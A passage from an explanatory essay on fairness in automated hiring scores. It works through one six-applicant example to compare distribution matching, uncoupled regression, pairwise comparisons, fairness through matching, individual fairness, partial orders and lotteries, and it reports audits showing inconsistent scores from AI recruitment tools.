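| Arctic Embed (v2, l) | 114 | 74% | −0.04 |

E5 strongly favoured the masculine version, which a comparison of groups could reveal. Arctic Embed (m) also moved people by an average of 162 places, but the gains and losses for each gender almost cancelled out, so a group comparison could miss these shifts. Jouanneau and colleagues caution that the average mostly reflects moves far down the list, where recruiters seldom look, so the top-ten figures matter more in practice.

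What an audit finds can also depend on the language of the CVs. In English, where the twins differed by only a few pronouns, the average shift was less than half a place for every model. An auditor who tested only English CVs would have missed the instability in French.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. If a tool ranked people by CV length, changing a name or pronoun would hardly affect the ranking. Jouanneau and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark are not evidence that a model is fair, and that the benchmark is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

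Neither test would help A. Changing A's name or pronouns leaves the career gap in place, so both versions of the CV could receive the same 40 points. An auditor could instead remove the gap and see whether the score rises to 70. That would show how many points A loses because of the gap, but someone would still have to decide whether a gap should lower the score at all.

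## What other information can tell a model who should get which score?

An employer that uses reference matching has one list of applicants with their features and another of fair scores with no names attached. Statisticians call the task of linking such lists uncoupled regression. *Uncoupled isotonic regression via minimum Wasserstein deconvolution* (Rigollet and Weed, 2018) gives the example of a government agency that knows people's wages and a bank that knows the prices of the same people's houses, with nothing to show which wage goes with which house.

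The two lists alone are not enough to determine who should get which score. Labelled pairs supply some of the missing links, and the order-preserving adjustment takes its order from the biased scores. Other methods use different information.

### Assuming that the score rises with one feature

Suppose one known feature, such as years of relevant experience, exactly determines the fair score, and the score never falls as that feature rises. The employer can then sort the applicants by experience and match them in order to the sorted scores, so that the most experienced applicant gets the highest score.

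Distribution matching works under this assumption. Rigollet and Weed prove that if two scoring rules $f$ and $g$ both rise with the same feature, the difference between the scores they give to the same people equals the Wasserstein distance between their score distributions:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|^p\Big)^{1/p} = W_p(\pi_f, \pi_g).$$

Here $\pi_f$ and $\pi_g$ are the two distributions, and $p=1$ gives the plain average of the differences. A distance of zero therefore means everyone has the right score. Any other rearrangement would break the assumed order.

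Real scores also contain noise, such as luck on the day of a test, which makes sorting give wrong answers. Suppose experience makes no difference and everyone deserves a 60, but noise spreads the listed scores from 50 to 70. Sorting by experience would give the most experienced person a 70 and the least experienced a 50, as if experience were worth 20 points.

Rigollet and Weed's method allows for this. It considers every rising function, adds the noise to its values, and picks the function whose resulting distribution is closest to the listed scores. The method approaches the right function as the lists grow, but very slowly. With paired data, the typical error in the hardest cases shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. Without pairs, it shrinks in proportion to $\log\log n/\log n$, and Rigollet and Weed prove that no method can improve on this rate. The next table leaves out the constants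 in both formulas.

| People | With pairs | Without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.15 |

Increasing the number of people a thousandfold cuts the error by 90% with pairs, but only by about a third or less without them. The employer must also know how the noise is distributed. Otherwise it cannot rule out that everyone deserves the same score and all the variation is noise.

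The harder problem in hiring is finding a suitable feature. If the employer used the biased score as that feature, the method would keep A, B and C in their existing order, with A last.

### Assuming that the score is a weighted sum

Fair scores usually depend on several features. Assuming that the scores are a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights, may not be enough either. *Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression* (Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani, 2025) reviews when the two lists determine the weights.

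They do not when the features follow bell curves. Suppose two test results $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fair score is $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$. The score $0.8x_1-0.6x_2$ has exactly the same distribution, because the squares of the weights add up to 1 in both cases. Yet the correlation between the two scores is

$$0.6\times0.8-0.8\times0.6=0,$$

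so an employer that used the second score would do no better than a lottery. Infinitely many other pairs of weights also fit.

A theorem from 1939 shows that, under mild conditions, only bell curves cause this complete failure when the features are independent and share the same distribution. With other distributions, the lists determine the sizes of the weights but not which feature has which weight, and sometimes not whether a weight is positive or negative. The employer might learn that one test counts for 0.6 and the other for 0.8 without learning which is which.

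The weights are fully determined in some special cases, such as when one feature follows a bell curve with a non-zero mean and the other follows an exponential distribution. Balabdaoui and colleagues found no general rule for features with different distributions. An employer would be relying on the exact shapes of its data's distributions to work out what makes a good employee.

A few known pairs can help here too. *Unmatched data augmentation for classification with Linkit regression* (2026) combines a small matched sample with a much larger unmatched one and assumes that the same weights apply to both. It considers yes-or-no outcomes, so an unmatched list of them gives only the share of people with a "yes".

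### Asking who should rank higher

Experts may find it easier to say which of two applicants is better than to give each an exact score. Xu, Honda and colleagues (2019), in *Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data*, use such judgements to link the list of people to the list of scores. Their motivating example is income, because people who will not state their salary may still say who earns more than they do.

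For the six applicants, learning that A deserves a higher score than B reduces the 90 assignments that match the fair reference to 36. Learning that A deserves more than C, and C more than B, reduces them to 6. Two more comparisons, F over E and E over D, leave only the correct assignment.

Larger groups need many more comparisons. Each comparison at best halves the number of possible orders, so no procedure can guarantee that it will sort 100 people with fewer than 525 comparisons. Xu and colleagues avoid the need for so many by training a model on comparisons between some people and using it to score everyone.

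Their method starts from the average squared error of a model $h$, where $Y$ is the fair score:

$$E\big[(Y-h(X))^2\big] = E[Y^2] - 2E[Y\,h(X)] + E[h(X)^2].$$

The first term depends only on the list of fair scores and the last only on the list of people. Only the middle term depends on who should have which score, and comparisons can supply it. Suppose someone picks two people at random and records the one with the higher fair score. A person at percentile $u$ of the fair scores, written as a number from 0 to 1, wins with probability $u$. The model's average score for the winners, $X^+$, is therefore

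$$E[h(X^+)] = 2E[F_Y(Y)\,h(X)],$$

where $F_Y(Y)$ is the person's percentile. If fair scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the percentile is the same as the score, and the right-hand side is exactly the missing term. The developer can then minimise the true squared error without a single labelled person. Records of only the winners, or only the losers, are enough.

For other distributions, the method approximates each fair score by a straight-line function of its percentile. With $n_U$ unlabelled people and $n_R$ comparisons, the main theorem limits how much worse the trained model is than the best available one:

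$$\text{excess error} \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_R}}\right) + M \times \text{Err}.$$

The first two terms shrink with more data, at the usual rate for learning from labelled examples, but the last term does not. In that term, Err is the average gap between the fair scores and their straight-line approximations, and $M$ depends on how large the model's scores can be. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, even the best approximation is off by about 1.2 points on average.

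Xu and colleagues prove that every estimate of this kind has systematic error for at least one distribution. An employer can avoid the problem by predicting percentiles, which are evenly spread by definition and are enough to choose the top k.

In experiments on synthetic and benchmark data, linear models trained on comparisons did about as well as models trained on ordinary labels. Learning a ranking from the comparisons and then assigning the listed scores in that order was simpler but less accurate. One noisy score can shift the ranks of many other people.

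The theorem assumes that each comparison reflects the fair scores. If the managers who make the comparisons hold the career gap against A, they will rank A below B and C, and the model will learn to do the same.

### Choosing who is paired with whom

In Fairness Through Matching, Kim and colleagues show that every model with perfect parity implies a pairing of people from different groups who have the same score. Ordinary group matching leaves this pairing to the training process. Their method lets the developer choose the pairing before training, then penalises score differences within each pair.

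If $T(x)$ is the partner of a person with features $x$, the penalty is the average difference between partners' scores:

$$\Delta\text{MDP}(f,T) = E_s\big|f(X,s)-f(T(X),s')\big|,$$

where $s$ is the person's group and $s'$ the partner's. Kim and colleagues call this matched demographic parity. Training minimises the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

With squared loss and a very large $\lambda$, both applicants in a pair receive the average of their two biased scores. The next table shows the results for three of the six possible pairings.

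| Pairing | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average squared error against fair scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–F, B–D, C–E | 60 | 55 | 65 | 55 | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| A–D, B–E, C–F | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| A–D, B–F, C–E | 50 | 65 | 65 | 50 | 65 | 65 | 116.7 |

All three pairings satisfy parity. The first is correct because both people in each pair have the same fair score. The second pairs people by rank within each group and gives the same scores as ordinary group matching.

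The correct pairing halves the error but doesn't put the pairs in the right order. C and E now have the highest scores, so an employer with two jobs would hire them, even though their fair scores are 60 and those of A and F are 70. The penalty gives A and F the same score without comparing them with anyone else. If the employer also knows the fair reference, 6 assignments remain, one for each way of giving 50, 60 and 70 to the three pairs.

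In practice nobody knows the correct pairing, so Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to choose one. The first minimises the total squared distance between partners' features. For each training step, the program draws equally many people from each group and finds the best pairing among them. The second also takes the training labels into account, by minimising the average of

$$\|x_1-x_2\|^2 + \alpha|y_1-y_2|.$$

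A large $\alpha$ favours partners with the same label.

Pairing people by their features rules out some of the strange models that satisfy parity. In the earlier example of two models with perfect parity, the one that treats both groups alike implicitly pairs people with the same feature value, while the one that reverses its rule for one group pairs people whose values are ½ apart.

Close partners should also help with fairness in smaller subsets, such as older applicants, because partners are then more likely to belong to the same subset. Suppose the model's score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between features, and the average difference within pairs is at most $\delta$. For any subset $A$, Kim and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups' average scores is at most

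$$L\sqrt{E\|X-T(X)\|^2} + \text{TV}_A + U\delta.$$

The first term depends on how far apart partners are. The developer cannot control $\text{TV}_A$, the total variation distance between the two groups' features within the subset. $U$ is larger for rarer subsets.

Kim and colleagues tested this on German credit data and Dutch census data, with gender as the protected attribute. They compared their method with a standard constrained-training method, a penalty on the squared gap in average scores, and an adversary. All four methods had the same gap in average scores over the full dataset. The next table shows the gaps between women's and men's rates of positive predictions within subsets.

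| Subset | Constrained training | Squared-gap penalty | Adversary | Pairing by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German data, older people | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| German data, younger people | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.077 |
| Dutch data, married people | 0.258 | 0.372 | 0.237 | 0.204 |
| Dutch data, unmarried people | 0.061 | 0.131 | 0.095 | 0.068 |

Pairing had the smallest gap in three of the four subsets. The German results are uncertain because each test set had only 200 people, and the standard errors for younger people were between 0.032 and 0.047. The Dutch data had more than 12,000 test cases, and pairing's advantage over constrained training is clear for married people.

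The researchers also counted people whose decision changed in the wrong direction for parity, such as women whom an unconstrained model accepted and the fairer model rejected. Pairing produced 11 such changes in the Adult census data, compared with 35 to 106 for the other methods. In the Dutch data, pairing produced 10, slightly more than the 8 from constrained training. This test treats the unconstrained model's decisions as the right starting point, so it cannot detect applicants like A, whom that model already ranks too low.

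Adding labels to the pairing raised accuracy slightly in the Adult data, from 0.826 to 0.830 at the same level of parity, and reduced the average gap in error rates between women and men from 0.027 to 0.020. But biased labels lead to biased pairs. If past managers rejected A because of the career gap, a large $\alpha$ makes A more likely to be paired with a man they rejected than with an equally qualified man they accepted.

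Even without labels, the pairing depends on how the developer measures distance. Kim and colleagues rescaled numerical features to run from 0 to 1 and gave each category its own yes-or-no column. Two people with different occupations therefore differ in two columns, which adds 2 to their squared distance, while the largest possible age difference adds only 1. No principle of fairness justifies this ratio. The guarantee of parity holds for any pairing, so a low penalty doesn't show that the pairs make sense.

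### Matching people with the same outcome

A developer can also match score distributions separately within cells of comparable people. This prevents scores from being swapped between cells, but not within them. If the cells are based on the true outcome, such as whether an employee did well, this matching gives equalised odds at every cutoff.

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of cells matters. In one experiment, they used Dutch census data to predict who had a high-level occupation. They removed half of the women with such occupations from the data, so that 20% of the remaining women and 62% of the men had one. They then adjusted a trained model's scores in two ways.

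| Scores | Gap in rates of positive predictions | Gap in error rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.296 | 0.055 | 0.896 |
| Matched across the whole groups | 0.006 | 0.258 | 0.813 |
| Matched within each outcome | 0.257 | 0.024 | 0.881 |

Matching whole groups almost eliminated the gap in positive predictions but made the gap in error rates nearly five times as large. Matching within outcomes more than halved the gap in error rates, with little loss of accuracy, but left most of the gap in positive predictions in place.

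The first result follows from arithmetic. Suppose 20 of 100 women and 62 of 100 men have a positive outcome, and a model accepts 41 people from each group. Even if it ranks everyone perfectly, it must accept 21 women with a negative outcome and reject 21 men with a positive one. The two groups' error rates add up to 0.42, the difference between 62% and 20%. Parikh and colleagues cite a proof that no model with exact parity can have a smaller total.

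Matching only the average scores within each outcome did not help. The gap in error rates was between 0.051 and 0.082, about the same as before or worse.

Matching within outcomes is also more robust than whole-group matching when the groups' rates of positive outcomes change. When the researchers trained models on data with equal rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal rates, the gap in positive predictions after whole-group matching grew from 0.02 to 0.19. After matching within outcomes, the gap in error rates stayed between 0.03 and 0.05.

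The evidence is less consistent for methods that match a network's internal representations instead of its scores. On the Adult data, the gap in error rates was 0.28 without adjustment. After matching within outcomes, it was 0.08 in the paper's main results but between 0.41 and 0.48 in its run-by-run results, so the method either removed most of the gap or made it worse.

Even when a model matches score distributions separately for each outcome, people with the same outcome can still have the wrong scores. Parikh and colleagues describe a disease that is usually more severe in one group. If a model gives patients with the disease the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same score will correspond to different severities in each group. A doctor who treats the highest scorers first could then choose the wrong patients, even though the distributions match exactly.

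The Dutch experiment also took the recorded outcomes as correct, which an employer with biased ratings could not do.

### Matching people with the same ability

A developer can also base cells on qualifications they consider legitimate, such as a degree or relevant experience. Among people with the same qualifications, women's and men's scores should have the same distribution. But if the qualifications include years of experience, a career gap may put A among less experienced applicants, and matching within that cell will not correct the loss.

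*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) goes further and matches people by ability. In its example, a student's ability influences homework and class participation, which influence next year's grade. Gender also influences homework and participation, through bias, and so does chance, such as a distracting neighbour.

To test for counterfactual fairness, they work out a student's ability from the observed features, change the student's gender, and draw new features at random from students of that gender with the same ability. The model passes if the distribution of predicted grades stays the same. They prove that this condition is equivalent to demographic parity at every level of ability, which is stronger than the population-wide parity that Silva had shown is not enough for counterfactual fairness.

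The best prediction under this condition applies the order-preserving adjustment separately at each ability level, so it ranks students only against others of the same gender and ability.

Ability varies continuously, so the practical method divides it into bands. Wide bands mix people with different abilities, but narrow bands contain too few people to estimate a distribution. With two groups and a typical smoothness constant of 1, the paper's formula gives 15 bands for 10,000 people and 64 for a million. Apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining unfairness shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of people, so having a thousand times as many people lowers the guaranteed upper limit on unfairness to about a tenth.

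If the fair score is the measure of ability, the method puts one woman and one man from the six applicants in each cell: A with F, B with D, and C with E. Their adjusted scores match the first row of the pairing table, with 60 for A and F and 65 for C and E. The result is counterfactually fair, but people with less ability rank above people with more. This happens because the condition compares people only with others of the same ability, and the method otherwise stays as close as possible to the original predictions.

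Generali Lince and colleagues also assume that the developer already knows how to calculate ability from a person's features and group. Learning how to do this is most of an employer's problem, because an employer that could calculate A's ability correctly despite the career gap could rank applicants by ability directly.

Kim and colleagues show that, under a simple causal model, pairing people by their features achieves something similar without a separate measure of ability. The model assumes that the features depend on one another in the same linear way in both groups and that the noise follows bell curves of the same shape. The closest pairing then matches each person with their counterfactual self in the other group. Bias that affects only women with career gaps doesn't fit this model.

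### Giving similar people similar scores

Individual fairness, an idea from the 2011 paper by Dwork and co-authors, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. A common form of the rule is

$$|s_i-s_j| \le L\,d(i,j),$$

where $d(i,j)$ measures how different two people are and $L$ limits how quickly scores may change. Unlike a pairing, this rule covers everyone, including people in the same group.

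Suppose the employer had a perfect measure, one that gave the difference between any two people's fair scores, and set $L=1$. A and F would then need the same score, as would B and D, and C and E. Neighbouring pairs could differ by at most 10 points. Of the 90 assignments that match the fair reference, only 2 satisfy this rule: the fair scores and their exact reverse, in which A and F get 50 while B and D get 70. The reverse passes because the rule limits the size of differences but not their direction. Knowing that one person should score above another, such as A above B, would be enough to identify the fair scores.

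Real similarity measures are much less informative, and Kim and colleagues consider the reliance on them a major obstacle to using individual fairness in practice. The developer has to decide, for example, whether a career gap makes two applicants different. The rule corrects the bias only if the gap does not count as a difference, because A must then receive nearly the same score as an otherwise identical applicant without a gap. The developer must therefore decide what a fair score should depend on before the rule can help.

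Similarity alone also does not guarantee parity. If the employer measures similarity by the biased scores, leaving those scores unchanged satisfies the rule with $L=1$, and the average gap between women and men remains 20 points. More generally, the gap in average scores can be as large as $L$ times the average distance between partners when the two groups are paired as closely as possible, so the rule guarantees a small gap only when the groups are similar.

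Enforcing parity can in turn break the rule. Group matching gives C a 70 and D a 50, although both started with 60. A model can satisfy both conditions by giving everyone the same score, or by giving A and F 50, B and E 60, and C and D 65. In the second case, the women and men have the same three scores, and people with similar biased scores have similar new ones. But F, who started with the highest score, now ties with A for the lowest.

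Supporters of individual fairness would say that parity is the wrong goal if the groups really differ in relevant ways. Supporters of parity would reply that a measure based on biased records makes the groups look more different than they are. Knowing how similar people's records are doesn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the records are fair.

Fairness Through Matching is partly an attempt to combine the two ideas. Kim and colleagues tested how often a model's decision stayed the same when they changed only the protected attribute. With pairing, the decision stayed the same for 93.5% of people in the Adult data, compared with 89.9% to 91.5% for the other three methods. Pairing also did best in the German and Dutch data. In the bank marketing data, where the protected attribute was age, the squared-gap penalty did slightly better, at 97.8% compared with 97.2% for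 pairing. The test covers only one narrow kind of similarity, because changing A's recorded gender leaves the career gap in place.

### Comparing the fixes

The next table compares these methods with labelled pairs and the order-preserving adjustment. The last column shows how many of the 90 assignments remain possible for the six applicants if the employer also knows the fair reference. The added information is assumed to be correct, except for the existing order, which is wrong for the women in this example.

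| Method | Information needed | What remains undetermined | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference matching alone | Fair score distribution | Who gets which score | 90 |
| Reference and group matching | Also everyone's group | Who gets which score within each group | 36 |
| Labelled pairs | Fair scores of some people | Everyone else's scores, unless similar people have similar fair scores | 30 if A is labelled |
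| Keeping the existing order | Everyone's group and a reliable order within it | Nothing, but errors in the order remain | 1, the wrong one |
| Score rises with one feature | The right feature and the distribution of the noise | Nothing in theory, but noisy data require enormous samples | 1 |
| Score is a weighted sum | The right features and the distribution of the noise | Often the weights, with infinitely many possibilities for bell curves | Depends on the features |
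| Pairwise comparisons | Unbiased judgements of who deserves more | The order of people whom the comparisons do not connect | 36 after A over B, 1 after the four comparisons above |
| Pairing across groups | The right partner for each person | Which pair gets which score | 6 |
| Matching within outcomes | Everyone's group and true outcome | Who gets which score within each outcome and group | 12, or 4 with a fair reference for each cell |
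| Matching within ability levels | Everyone's group and ability | Which level gets which scores, and who gets which score within a level and group | 6, or 1 with a fair reference for each level |
| Similar scores for similar people | A correct measure of similarity | The direction of the ranking, and more if the measure is loose | 2 with a perfect measure |

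## Does each person have a correct score to restore?

The six-applicant example assumes that A deserves a 70. The permutation problem depends on a similar assumption, because a person can receive the wrong score only if there is a right score for that person. Real employers have no record of each applicant's fair score, and it is not obvious that each applicant has one.

### What the employer wants to measure

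*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the qualities a decision should depend on from the data that stand in for them. The construct space contains the qualities themselves, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. The observed space contains what an employer can measure, such as years of experience. A fair score depends on the construct space, but a model can use only the observed space.

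Nobody can observe how accurately the data reflect the qualities, so every method has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means the measurements are close to the truth. "We're all equal" means the qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group. The first leaves A at 40, and the second implies only that the women's scores should have the same distribution as the men's, so neither assumption gives A a 70.

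The right score also depends on what the employer is looking for. In Friedler and colleagues' example, a college could select applicants for their achievements so far or for their potential at birth, and a talented student from a poor school would do much better by the second standard. Similarly, if A's skills went out of date during the career gap, an employer who needs someone productive on the first day could reasonably deduct some of the 30 points, while one hiring for the next ten years might deduct none.

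Outcomes have the same problem. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version of the framework that separates creditworthiness from loan default, its observable stand-in. In hiring, the equivalent is the difference between doing a job well and getting a good rating from a supervisor.

### How far experts agree

Brotto and colleagues' method relies on experts to supply the fair distribution and the labelled scores. Studies of hiring suggest that experts would disagree about both.

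*Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Howes and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 estimates of how closely interviewers' ratings agree, with a total sample of 32,428. The average correlation was 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 for those who held separate interviews. Panel members hear the same answers, so a candidate's bad day lowers every member's rating. The 0.44 figure is therefore a better guide to whether another interviewer on another day would give the same score.

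Structure makes interviews more reliable. An earlier review of 111 studies, which Judge, Higgins and Cable cite, found an average reliability of 0.59 for highly structured individual interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones.

Averaging several interviewers reduces the noise. If two interviewers' scores have a correlation of $r$ and their errors are independent and equally large, the average of $k$ interviewers has a correlation of

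$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

with the average that an unlimited number of them would give. For $r=0.44$, this is 0.66 with one interviewer and 0.84 with three. Reaching 0.95 takes twelve, so an employer who wanted 100 labelled applicants of that quality would need 1,200 interviews.

Recruiters also disagree about CVs. Kickresume, a company that makes CV-writing software, gave each recruiter the same 100 pairs of CVs and job adverts and asked whether the candidate was a good match. The average kappa was 0.49, according to HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes*. If recruiters say "yes" half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means they agree on about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

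Ross Clennett's *Recruiters remain terrible at assessing skills from reading a resume* (2024) describes a study with a worse result. Recruiters estimated the chance that a candidate would pass an interview, and two recruiters' estimates for the same CV differed by an average of 41 percentage points. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 would differ by only 33 on average, so the recruiters must often have given extreme estimates in opposite directions.

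People's later job performance does not fully establish what their correct scores were, because supervisors only partly agree when they rate the same worker. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found an average correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings of the same worker. The average was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for other jobs.

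A fair score may exist even when experts disagree. They may be measuring the same quality with a lot of noise, in which case averaging their scores gives a better estimate of it. But they may also value different qualities. If one manager values speed and another values care, averaging their scores gives the two qualities equal weight, and perhaps neither manager thinks that is right.

### Some people are ahead and others are too close to call

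Experts who can estimate fair scores only roughly may still be able to put some applicants in order. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, give the example of three candidates with scores of 82, 68 and 67, each accurate to within 3 points. An employer with two interview places would normally take the first two, although the third candidate may well be better than the second. Salem and colleagues instead propose a partial order, which ranks one person above another only when the evidence clearly supports it and leaves other pairs unranked.

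The same idea applies to the three women in the running example. Suppose experts can only give a range for each woman's fair score.

| Applicant | Biased score | Range for the fair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 66 to 74 |
| B | 50 | 46 to 62 |
| C | 60 | 48 to 64 |

The ranges for B and C overlap almost completely. If every value within a range is equally likely and the scores are independent, B has a 38% chance of deserving a higher score than C, so nobody could call it an error to swap them. But A's lowest value is higher than the highest value for B or C. The ranges therefore allow only two of the six possible orders, both with A first.

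If the employer has two interview places for these women, it can defend choosing A and B or A and C, but not B and C, the pair it would choose by keeping the order of the biased scores. The objection to misassignment therefore requires only that some people are clearly ahead of others who take their places, not that anyone has an exact fair score.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a rule for rankings. A ranking method is $\phi$-fair if, for every person $x$ and every position $k$,

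$$P(x \text{ is ranked in the top } k) \ge \phi \times P(x \text{ is among the } k \text{ best}).$$

The probability on the right comes from the evidence about people's merit, and $\phi$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strict the rule is. At $\phi=1$, A must always come first, and B must take second place 38% of the time. At $\phi=0.5$, B must have at least a 19% chance of second place. At $\phi=0$, there is no constraint. Always ranking C ahead of B breaks the strict rule, even though C probably deserves more.

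Devic, Kempe and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, extend the rule to cases where people prefer different jobs. They argue that each job should go to the most qualified person who wants it if everyone's merit is certain, but that uncertainty about merit justifies giving others a chance.

The ranges are the weak point because they allow for random error but not for a bias that all the experts share, such as one against career gaps. Salem and colleagues accept that their approach cannot correct undetected errors. They add that two reasonable ways of calculating the ranges can lead to different selections, and that a cautious employer might reject people whose ranges are wide.

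US courts have accepted a simple version called banding, in which an employer treats scores within the margin of error as equal. Salem and colleagues argue that employers could also adjust the ranges for biases that affect particular groups, if they design the method in advance. That would avoid the after-the-fact change the Supreme Court rejected in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. But ranges that depend on race or sex could still conflict with the ban on adjusting test scores by group.

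### Choosing by lottery

When candidates are too close to rank, an employer could draw lots. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, based on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, which would give one a 51% chance of survival and the other 49%. Always giving it to the first ignores the second patient's claim, which is almost as strong. Broome's solution is a lottery that gives people with stronger claims a better chance.

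If the three women's fair scores measure the strength of their claims to one job, A's chance of getting it is 70/(70+50+60), or 39%. C has a 33% chance and B 28%. The expected fair score of the person hired is 61, compared with 70 if the employer simply chose A. Jain and colleagues recognise the problem and cite Brad Hooker's objection that it would be very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won the kidney over one with a 99% chance.

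They therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots for the rest among people near the cutoff. They tested this on data about 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no assistance. A model predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year, so that help could be directed to them. When the researchers selected the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those selected did stay unemployed that long, averaged over three types of model. Drawing lots for half the places reduced that share by only 0.8%.

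When several employers use the same model, a lottery also reduces the share of applicants whom every employer rejects. Suppose five employers each accept a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same scores, all five reject the same 75%. If each holds a separate lottery in which everyone has an equal chance, the share rejected by all five falls to $0.75^5$, or about 24%.

Lotteries and misassigned scores both give places to people who would not otherwise get them, but an employer that holds a lottery can tell applicants that chance played a part, state the odds and limit the draw to people who are nearly equal. Misassigned scores look like ordinary judgements of merit. They can also follow a pattern, such as ranking everyone with a career gap too low, so the same person can lose every time. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery for a similar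 reason. Although judges often disagree about the same case, social biases concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

A lottery does not repair biased scores either. Suppose the employer has two jobs and uses the biased scores of all six applicants. In a partial lottery, the employer might give one job to F and draw lots for the other among C, D and E, the three people closest to the cutoff, which would leave A with no chance of a job.

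### Identical CVs with different scores

Some scoring errors can be identified without any theory of merit. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) describes the campaign group's tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The group set up ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One staff member applied to all the legal officer listings with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist listings. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, the applicants repeated scripted answers.

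| What Talenteria scored | Lowest score out of 10 | Highest score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal officer CV | 5.5 | 7.23 |
| Technologist CV | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Legal officer interview | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The legal officer's CV received scores of 5.5 and 7.23 for the same job, so at least one of them must be wrong by 0.865 points or more, whatever the fair score is. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist's CV a 28% match in eight of ten applications.

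The differences on Talenteria were large enough to affect decisions. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers later set the platform to reject applicants who scored below 6 and to send those between 6 and 9 to an interview. Two of the identical legal officer applications scored below 6, while the others scored above it. The platform also applied the rule inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

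These tests used free trials and only two people's own CVs. Talenteria told Privacy International that it has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5. It also pointed out that qualified human reviewers may weigh the same CV differently (Talenteria, 2026). The figures on interviewers and recruiters support this, but an employer that buys scoring software may reasonably expect it to be more consistent than people.

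Newer models can be more consistent and still make systematic errors. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine language models score applications for ten jobs, four times each. The average standard deviation between repeat scores was at most 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and some models varied less. At 0.50, ten scores would typically span about 1.5 points, which is close to the ranges on Talenteria.

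The nine models also ranked candidates in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. They agreed much more closely than human interviewers do, but they also shared some irrelevant preferences. They all gave lower scores to cover letters written by two small models that applicants can run for free on a laptop. In the worst combination, about 1.8 of 25 stronger candidates lost out to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters. "Stronger" here means the candidate's CV was closer to the job description, so this result does need a measure of merit, though a simple one.

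Submitting the same CV several times would not reveal a preference of this kind, or a consistent deduction for a career gap.

### Parity as a goal for groups only

If fair scores for individuals are so hard to establish, an organisation might aim only for equal results between groups. Friedler and colleagues describe two versions of this position. In the first, "we're all equal" is a factual belief that the groups have similar abilities. In the second, it is a policy of disregarding any current differences between the groups because they come from causes outside people's control, such as the quality of a neighbourhood school. A college that wants to admit students from different social classes at about the same rate could adopt this policy without claiming to know what any applicant deserves.

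Demographic parity is a condition on groups, not on their members, so on this view the permutation problem is not a failure of parity. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are alike in the construct space, methods that equalise their results are non-discriminatory in the sense that they do not change the distances between groups much relative to the distances within them.

Anyone who uses this defence has to give up any claim about individuals. Friedler and colleagues measure the change within a group by matching its members' qualities to its members' results in whatever way fits best, without checking that each result belongs to the right person. By this measure, the women's scores after group matching are no different from their fair scores, even though each woman has the wrong score.

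The factual version also assumes that the groups really are alike. Friedler and colleagues show that if they are not, equalising the results discriminates against the better-performing group, because its members receive worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group. The policy version doesn't need this assumption, but the organisation then has to defend its choice of which differences to ignore.

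Neither version gives A an answer. An employer committed to parity can explain why it hired one woman and one man, but it needs another standard to explain why the woman it hired was C.
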